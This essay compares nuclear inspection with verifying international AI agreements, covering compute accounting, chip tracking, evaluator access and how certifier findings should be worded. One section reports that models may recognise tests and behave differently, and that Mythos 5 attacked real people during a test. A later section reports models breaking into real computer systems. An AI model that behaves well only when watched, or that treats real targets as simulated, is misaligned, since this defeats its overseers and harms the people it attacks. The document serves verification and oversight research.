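Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately if states let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits to count the chips in each data centre and install cameras that would show if anyone removed them.

It is harder to establish what the chips have been doing. The main proposal is compute accounting, which resembles the material balance in a nuclear plant:

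1. The developer declares every large job, with its code, data and some intermediate results.
2. Inspectors re-run randomly chosen parts of these jobs to see if they get similar results.
3. They estimate how much work the chips did in total, for example from the electricity they used.
4. They subtract the declared work. What remains should be too little for a forbidden training run.

The re-running could happen in a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. Inspectors would supply and protect the computers so that nobody could rig the results, and the inspected state would control what information left the building.

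Small errors matter at a large data centre, just as they do at a large fuel plant. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic). If a chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 556,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors could not explain 5% of them, the missing hours would be enough for nearly eight runs of that size.

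Other devices could reduce what an inspector misses. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips, and security features inside the chips could produce signed logs of their work. But a developer might forge a training record that passes the re-running test, and researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion.

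Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what chips can do by restricting their connections. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because sending text requires little data, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would need to watch the cables but would not have to see any code.

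### Chips and models outside the declaration

A state could also cheat outside its declared data centres. It could build a secret one, use smuggled or unrecorded chips, rent computing power in another country, or train a model and never show it to the inspectors.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking advanced chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle track the chips from the factory. Data centres are harder to find, and developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites.

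A register of chips would have to be almost complete. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips would finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days, well within the gap between twice-yearly inspections. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. A register that covered 99.9% of those would miss at least 1,500. A higher limit would leave more room for missed chips, but it would also permit more capable models.

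For new chips, Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample at every stage from manufacture to destruction. Chips sold before the tracking began are a bigger problem, because inspectors would have to reconstruct past sales, much as nuclear inspectors reconstructed South Africa's past production of enriched uranium.

The draft treaty would try to find existing chips through intelligence agencies, compulsory reports, sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which a party can demand at a suspect site. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But a state could split about 1,000 chips into 63 groups of 16, and distributed training might let it use them together, though less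 efficiently.

A more ambitious idea is to build chips that refuse forbidden work or stop running without regular permission. Such chips would limit even a hidden data centre, but nobody has yet made them secure enough. Whoever granted permission could also shut down another country's AI systems, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

A state can rent computing abroad, train a model there and download it. Nuclear programs have no close equivalent, because enriched uranium has to be physically shipped. Inspectors could correctly count every chip in one country and miss a training run that its government had paid for in another. The agreement would therefore have to include every country with large data centres, or at least require cloud companies to report their customers.

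A developer could also show inspectors a harmless model and keep a more capable one hidden. Scher and Thiergart describe ways to confirm that the model being tested is the one the developer trained or released. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tried running confidential tests with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, using chips designed to keep each side's data secret from the other. But confirming which model was tested cannot show that the developer has no other model.

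People may be the best source of information about what is missing from a declaration. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might report a violation. But Iraq kept most of its program hidden despite employing thousands of scientists. A government could also restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal staff, and it would need fewer of them as AI systems took over more of the research.

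### What is ready and what is still research

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI versions of 24 IAEA tools and discussed three in detail. Krawec is more interested in what could begin soon.

Krawec rated a public database of open sources as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries. An AI version could include patents and shipping records for chips. It could reveal something a state had left out of its declaration, as the trade press might have done for Iraq's centrifuges, but only if somebody had published a clue.

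Voluntary reporting by developers rated medium because it depends on their goodwill. A compulsory, confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre rated low because no international body can demand one. It would also be the least useful for checking completeness.

Krawec recommends comparing open sources, voluntary disclosures, and inspections or other third-party checks, as the IAEA does. But voluntary reports and inspections of declared data centres would both miss a project the state chose to conceal.

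Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, though physical access could often make up for missing technology. The proposals of 2024 and 2025 put the main methods at very different stages:

| Method | Readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Usable once states grant access | Chips at undeclared sites |
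| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Usable with little preparation | A small, loyal group |
| Satellite images and public sources | In use, but only as supplements | A data centre underground or in an ordinary-looking building |
| Confidential tests on secure chips | Early versions exist | A model that the developer withholds |
| Re-running jobs and measuring electricity use | Needs research | Violations smaller than the measurement error |
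| Network taps | Needs research, and some versions need redesigned hardware | Data that the tap cannot reach or decrypt |
| Chips that report their location or refuse forbidden work | Needs much stronger security | Older chips without these features |

The methods that could reveal an undeclared project soonest are mostly familiar from Iraq: informants, satellite images and searches of suspect sites. Newer technical methods help mainly at places inspectors already know about.

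### Models that may recognise a test

AI inspection has another weakness that nuclear inspection does not. A uranium sample gives the same reading whether or not anyone is trying to deceive the inspector, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Even if a developer declared every chip and handed over the right model, inspectors could still get a misleading result.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reported results from pre-release tests of AI models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model could have considered this and then acted as it would have anyway, so the figure does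 not measure how often its behavior changed.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of a test affects what its models do. cheema (2026) reports in an online critique, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal workings linked suspicion of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how much the choices changed or in which direction. This is a fair complaint, because readers need to know the direction to judge whether the tests made the model look safer than it was.

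Without that information, two explanations can fit the same good result. AISI and Anthropic studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, attacked real people during a test, and they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and the models' awareness of being tested. If the second is right, the good behaviour may not continue outside tests.

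Bad behaviour is more informative. AISI's own investigation of the incident found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. A model can be wrong about whether its situation is real, as Mythos 5 was.

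Evaluators can repeat a test far more often than nuclear inspectors can visit a plant. Suppose a model fails to suspect a test in 4% of runs and misbehaves in half of those. Each run then has a 2% chance of exposing it, and 100 independent runs have an 87% chance of exposing it at least once. But the runs may share a weakness, as the inspections of Iraq did. If the model suspects a test whenever a scenario offers a chance to do serious harm, it might behave well in every such run, and evaluators would learn little from another thousand runs of the same kind.

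### What outside evaluators can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some evaluators now have much better access to AI companies than the IAEA had to Tuwaitha in the 1980s. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

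METR's six-member team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. This should help with completeness, because an evaluator who works alongside the staff may hear about a project that nobody thought to declare.

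Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can remove information in agreed categories, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Evaluators may still be unable to show the public why they reached a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers knew what kind of evidence was missing but had to trust METR's account of what that evidence showed.

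In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication. A group can only report on what falls within its scope, so the scope matters as much here as the list of strategic points did at Tuwaitha.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies were unusually open, but an outsider would find it hard to confirm that a company had no more capable model elsewhere.

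These arrangements are also voluntary, and each covers a single company. METR could know everything about Anthropic and still be unable to tell the Chinese government whether the United States was training a forbidden model at a military site. A neutral inspector would need the right to inspect sites across the whole country, and ways to discover projects that the companies might not know about.

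### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In some ways AI should be easier to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can count chips because they are separate objects, whereas uranium often moves through a plant as powder or gas, and some of it sticks to the pipes. Iraq extracted uranium from its own phosphate ore, but few countries could make advanced chips without outside help. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, which satellites may detect in infrared images.

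These advantages apply mainly to the hardware. Baker and colleagues chose to account for computing because data and algorithms take up so little space. Someone can copy a finished model to another building without changing the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing, whereas it could reveal the theft of a fuel element.

Past violations are also harder to detect in AI programs than in nuclear ones. Inspectors found particles of nuclear material at Tarmiya months after the work there had stopped. When a secret training run ends, the chips can return to permitted work, and the developer can delete the records. Inspectors would need to monitor the chips during the run or have logs that the developer could not alter.

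Limits on AI training also go out of date. The IAEA can keep the same significant quantities for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times their proposed limit. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit two years later. Inspectors could then truthfully report that nobody had broken the limit, even as models became more capable.

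The draft treaty lets its members change the limits, and would restrict research that makes AI more capable. But a researcher can develop a better training method with far less equipment than a large training run needs, so inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing could hold indefinitely. They think inspection could instead give governments time to understand the newest AI abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

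## What an AI certifier should claim

A certifier that finds a state has kept to a limit on computing has not shown that the state's AI is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could prove that a model took fewer than the permitted number of operations to train, someone would still have to determine whether the limit dealt with the danger. The certifier should therefore name the rule it checked and claim nothing wider. It should also say how much of the state it could check, because people misread the IAEA's reports on Iraq on this point.

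### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A certifier might make any of three claims about a state's AI program, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

1. What the state declared is correct.
2. We found no sign of anything undeclared.
3. There is nothing undeclared.

To support the first claim, inspectors have to take their own measurements at the declared data centres, for example by counting chips and re-running parts of training jobs. They don't need to look anywhere else. The IAEA had good evidence of this kind about Iraq's reactor fuel in 1990.

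The second claim gives little assurance unless inspectors looked outside the declaration with methods that would probably have found undeclared activity if there was any. Inspectors who never searched could also truthfully report finding no sign of a secret data centre. The certifier should therefore state, alongside the claim, how likely the inspections were to detect such activity.

A certifier can use a blind test to estimate what share of data centres its method detects. It picks a country whose data centres it already knows, gives its analysts satellite images and trade records but no list of sites, and counts how many they find. If they find 6 out of 10, the method detects about 60% of ordinary data centres, and probably a smaller share of those that someone has tried to hide.

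To make the third claim, inspectors need a reliable figure for everything the state could possess and must account for nearly all of it. The IAEA came closest when it reconstructed South Africa's uranium production, and even then it reported only that it had found no indication that anything was missing. For AI chips, that figure would have to come from sales and shipping records, which may omit smuggled chips. A certifier should hardly ever make the third claim about a large country.

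Governments can use the odds formula to move from the second claim towards the third, but each has to start with its own estimate of how likely the state was to cheat. Rivals and allies will start from different estimates. The certifier should give them all the same detection probability and leave the calculation to them.

### What a finding should contain

Each part of a sound finding answers a mistake that someone made with nuclear safeguards:

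| Part of the finding | The earlier mistake | What an AI certifier should write |
|---|---|---|
| The rule checked | In 1990 a British minister answered a question about Iraq's nuclear capability with what Iraq had declared | The exact limit, such as 10²⁶ operations in one training run |
| The sites and models examined | The IAEA reported on all inspected states together, and did not disclose how little of Tuwaitha its inspectors saw | A list of data centres and model versions |
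| The period | Iraq planned to take its reactor fuel just after the inspection of November 1990 | The first and last day covered |
| The access refused | The IAEA reported no indication of diversion in some states that it had no right to inspect | Each refusal or delay, with the state's reason |
| The violations that the methods could have caught | The IAEA "did not detect any event" in 1990, but gave no chance that it would have | The types and sizes of violation, with a detection probability for each |
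| What nobody examined | The IAEA did not warn readers in 1990 that it had not searched for secret plants | For example, military sites, or computing rented abroad |
| When the finding lapses | By late 2002, inspectors had been out of Iraq for almost four years | An expiry date, and the changes that would end the finding sooner |

Some AI evaluators already include several of these. METR, for example, printed the dates of its assessment, 16 February to 16 March 2026, at the top of its report on four AI companies.

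An expiry date on a certificate matters more for AI than for nuclear fuel, because a developer can alter a model overnight. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that a certificate should name the model version, safety settings and type of release it depends on. If any of these changed significantly, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Auditors would check a company's management once or twice a year, training runs and releases as they happened, and the behaviour of public models continuously.

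A refusal of access is harder to interpret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company (an "adverse inference") if the company has no good reason to refuse. Baker and colleagues note that governments could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, or make it a violation in itself. This would stop a state from gaining by keeping inspectors out. But in 2003 most of the Iraqi scientists whom inspectors asked to interview alone did not agree, even though Iraq had no nuclear weapons program to hide. A certifier would do better to report the refusal and, unless it has other evidence of a violation, draw no conclusion about the place concerned.

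### An invented case: the missing chips

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A certifier estimates from sales records that one state holds 1,000,000 advanced AI chips, give or take 150,000. In the first 90 days of 2027, inspectors account for 800,000. That leaves between 50,000 and 350,000 chips unaccounted for.

Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a training run makes use of 40% of that capacity. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so 50,000 chips could perform:

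50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

About 32,000 chips would have been enough to break the limit, and at least that many are missing. The certifier therefore cannot say whether a run above 10²⁶ took place in the state. The missing chips might have been used for one, or they might be broken, in storage, or scattered in groups too small to train a large model.

More inspections of data centres might not settle the question. If inspectors found another 200,000 chips, their count would match the central estimate of a million, but as many as 150,000 could still be missing. They would have to find more than 1,118,000 chips to be sure that fewer than 32,000 were missing. The state probably doesn't have that many, so the certifier needs a better estimate of the total.

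A fuller inventory might help with that. Krawec suggests that companies could list the memory, networking and cooling equipment in each data centre as well as the chips. Inspectors could compare these lists with what the state had bought. If the state had bought enough cooling equipment for a million chips but declared only 800,000, inspectors would have reason to ask where the rest was.

The evidence on the declared chips is much better. Suppose inspectors can explain 98% of the work these chips could have done. The other 2% equals the work of 16,000 chips training a model for the whole 90 days, or about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is half the limit. Suppose also that a test team disguised 20 small training runs as permitted work and the inspectors caught 18.

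A misleading summary of all this would be easy to write:

> Inspectors visited every declared data centre and verified 800,000 AI chips. They found no evidence of a training run above 10²⁶ operations. The state is complying with the agreement.

The first two sentences are true, and the large number makes the work seem thorough. But the third sentence covers the whole state, including the chips that inspectors never found. The certifier could honestly write this instead:

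> We checked whether anyone in the state carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations between 1 January and 31 March 2027. We found no such run at the declared data centres, but we cannot say whether one took place elsewhere. We accounted for 800,000 chips at 41 declared data centres and explained 98% of the work they could have done. The other 2% was too small for a run above the limit. In an earlier test, we caught 18 of 20 disguised training runs. We estimate that the state has between 850,000 and 1,150,000 chips, so at least 50,000 are missing from our count, which is enough for a run above the limit. We searched satellite images and public records for undeclared data centres and found none. In a test, this method found 6 of 10 data centres that each had about 50,000 chips and whose owners had not tried to hide them. The state refused to let us visit one military site, citing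 secrecy, and we did not check computing that it rented abroad. This finding lapses on 30 June 2027, or as soon as the state opens another large data centre.

The test results are rough estimates. Inspectors who catch 18 of 20 disguised runs might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the certifier should publish the number of tests as well as the percentage caught.

The certifier would also have to add up the unexplained work across reports. If 2% went unexplained in each of three quarters, the total would leave room for 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could break the limit by training slowly for nine months. Someone who read the three quarterly findings as a clean record would then be wrong, even though each finding was correct.

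The certifier could make one firm statement about the whole state. If the estimate of the total is right, no training run there exceeded 3 × 10²⁷ operations during those 90 days. Even if 350,000 missing chips and the unexplained 2% of the declared ones had all worked at full speed, they could have performed only about 2.8 × 10²⁷. Governments that wanted a definite answer could set their limit at 3 × 10²⁷, though that would permit runs 30 times larger.

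### Levels of assurance

Accountants already match the wording of a conclusion to the work behind it. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' (2022) version of an international standard distinguishes two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states the conclusion positively. For "limited assurance", the auditor accepts a higher risk and states the conclusion negatively, typically with the phrase "nothing has come to our attention". *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's accountancy institute, ICPAK, describes the same two levels for companies' reports on their environmental and social effects.

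A certifier could give both levels of assurance in one finding. In the invented case, it might give reasonable assurance about the declared chips and limited assurance about undeclared data centres, but it could give no assurance that the whole state had kept to the limit. The IAEA's broader conclusion mixes the two forms, since it is worded positively but rests partly on negative findings.

Brundage and colleagues have proposed four levels for audits of leading AI companies:

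| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Test one system for a few weeks, mostly trusting what the company tells them | Undisclosed systems and training runs, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Spend months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests | Undisclosed training runs and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
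| 3: high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and an account of its computing | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Monitor continuously with several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced visits | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

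The paper recommends the first level for all developers of leading models and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors could not detect an undisclosed training run at either level, so even an excellent audit would support only the claim that what the company showed them was in order. IAEA inspectors were in the same position at Tuwaitha. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

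The paper gives a sample conclusion for each level. The level 1 conclusion defines its scope well, specifying a three-week evaluation, the kind of access the auditors had, and the ability they tested for. It would be better with an estimate of how often such a test misses that ability.

The sample wording for level 3 is riskier because it ends "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", which claims that there is nothing undeclared. That claim might be justified for a company if auditors could monitor all its chips, but they would need to publish how much computing they could not explain. In the invented case, a certifier would be wrong to say this about the state.

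The independent teams at level 4 would help avoid the kind of blind spot inspectors shared in Iraq. Brundage and colleagues specify that the teams should have "no shared dependencies", so they should not all work from the same list of data centres.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

A review METR published in October 2026 is a good example of a qualified finding. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the company's report "far from adequate for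 confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reason for agreeing that the risk is low affects how long the finding should last. A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities should lapse when the company has a much more capable model, even if nothing else has changed. Someone who remembered only that METR had called the risk low could rely on the finding for too long.

The reviewers also doubted that their methods would detect a higher risk. The IAEA's statements about Iraq included no such admission. If the reviewers would probably have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model, their agreement should reassure readers only a little.

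METR's reviewers were also open about their access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The Australian standard-setter AUASB distinguishes between engagements in which the auditor checks someone else's measurement and those in which the auditor measures the subject directly. METR's review was closer to the first kind, while a certifier that counted chips itself would be doing the second.

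Anthropic could veto METR's review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic allowed a very critical review, which is some evidence that it was not using the veto to hide bad news. But outsiders cannot count the reviews a company has blocked, so a certifier should not accept a veto. A state that could block unfavourable findings would have a clean public record whatever inspectors found.

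METR had more access for another review in November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. These findings answer different questions, and a headline that METR had found the risk low would leave out the possibility that the models had crossed the threshold.

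In its wider assessment of Anthropic's research that month, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had removed had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Rival governments would give a certifier working between them the same reason for withholding almost everything it saw.

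In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. A limit of 10²⁶ operations avoids that problem because inspectors can agree on what would count as breaking it, while agreeing on whether a risk was "low" would be much harder.

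### Would such a qualified finding reassure anyone?

In the invented case, the finding should not reassure a government, because enough chips are missing that the state could break the agreement. A government might complain that it cannot use a finding with so many qualifications, but leaving them out would not change that risk. The IAEA's clean statements about Iraq falsely reassured people in the 1980s, and in 2003 American officials cited that failure as a reason to dismiss a finding that was correct.

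A state can also learn from the qualifications how to get a better report. The state in the example could produce sales records for the missing chips or open the military site. METR's experience suggests that caveats need not be permanent. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), deeper access allowed it to put limits on the risk without caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

Openness about problems may even increase trust. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, began as a sceptic but ended with a somewhat better opinion of Anthropic because it had been candid about its mistakes. This is only one blogger's reaction, and a rival government would have much more at stake.

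A long list of caveats can hide the main point, as technical detail did in the safeguards report that *Der Spiegel* obtained. A certifier should put its main result and the biggest gap in the same sentence, so that a minister could repeat it in parliament without misleading anyone. For example: "We found no forbidden training run at the declared data centres, but at least 50,000 chips are missing from our count."

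The objection is right that governments eventually need to make a yes-or-no decision about keeping to the agreement. They should decide in advance how many missing chips they will tolerate and for how long. If they wait until there is a finding, each side can choose the standard that suits the policy it already prefers, as both sides seem to have done over Iraq.

### Would a list of blind spots help cheats?

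Cheats often already know what a certifier cannot see, so publishing those gaps may not help them hide. Iraqi officials knew exactly which buildings at Tuwaitha the inspectors never entered. The people who did not know were mostly outside Iraq, including the governments that relied on the inspectors' reports.

Still, some details would help a cheat. The certifier could say it has a 60% chance of finding a data centre of 50,000 chips without explaining which kinds of building its analysts overlook. It could announce that it visits a random tenth of all sites each month without revealing which ones are next. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it was fair.

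The case for keeping some of the certifier's abilities secret is stronger. If North Korea had known how much the swipe samples from Yongbyon would reveal, it might never have allowed them. A certifier with a secret method could publish a detection probability of "at least 60%", calculated without counting that method. Its finding would then look slightly weaker than it was, which is safer than looking stronger. But the certifier should not use secrecy to avoid admitting that it has not looked somewhere.

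### After a miss

Even a careful certifier will sometimes miss a violation. It should then publish the cause, withdraw every finding the same fault could have affected, and recalculate its detection probability.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had left out, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

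Anthropic had examined the 141,000 transcripts on its list, but the list was incomplete, so checking them more carefully would not have revealed the fourth incident. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq on a much larger scale. Anthropic disclosed the error and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

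Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small test. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of finding all four. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than others, since they all came from tests built by the same outside partner. Hiding more known examples among the transcripts, including some of a different kind, would give a better estimate of how many incidents the search misses.

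Corrections should be as easy to find as the original claim. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which automatically filter for dangerous content. The blogger called the change "quiet". METR (2026) set a better example for certifiers. When it updated a review of an earlier Anthropic report in May, it published both versions with an appendix listing the differences.

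A certifier that withdraws a wrong finding should also review its other findings that relied on the same kind of evidence. The discoveries in Iraq weakened the IAEA's clean findings about other states where it had checked only declared material, such as Iran and Libya. Similarly, if an AI certifier missed a data centre because the owner had registered the chips as ordinary office equipment, it would need to reconsider its findings about every country where it had relied on the same register.

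The detection probability may also need more than a small adjustment. Suppose inspectors caught 18 of 20 disguised training runs, then missed a real one in a kind of building that their methods could not detect. The earlier tests did not measure detection in such buildings. The certifier should therefore publish a separate figure for them, which might be close to zero, instead of adding the miss to the earlier results and reporting 18 out of 21, or 86%.

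Once an AI certifier has fixed the fault, it should run new tests and publish those results too. In 2003 the IAEA had no published detection rate to weigh against what it had missed in Iraq before 1991.
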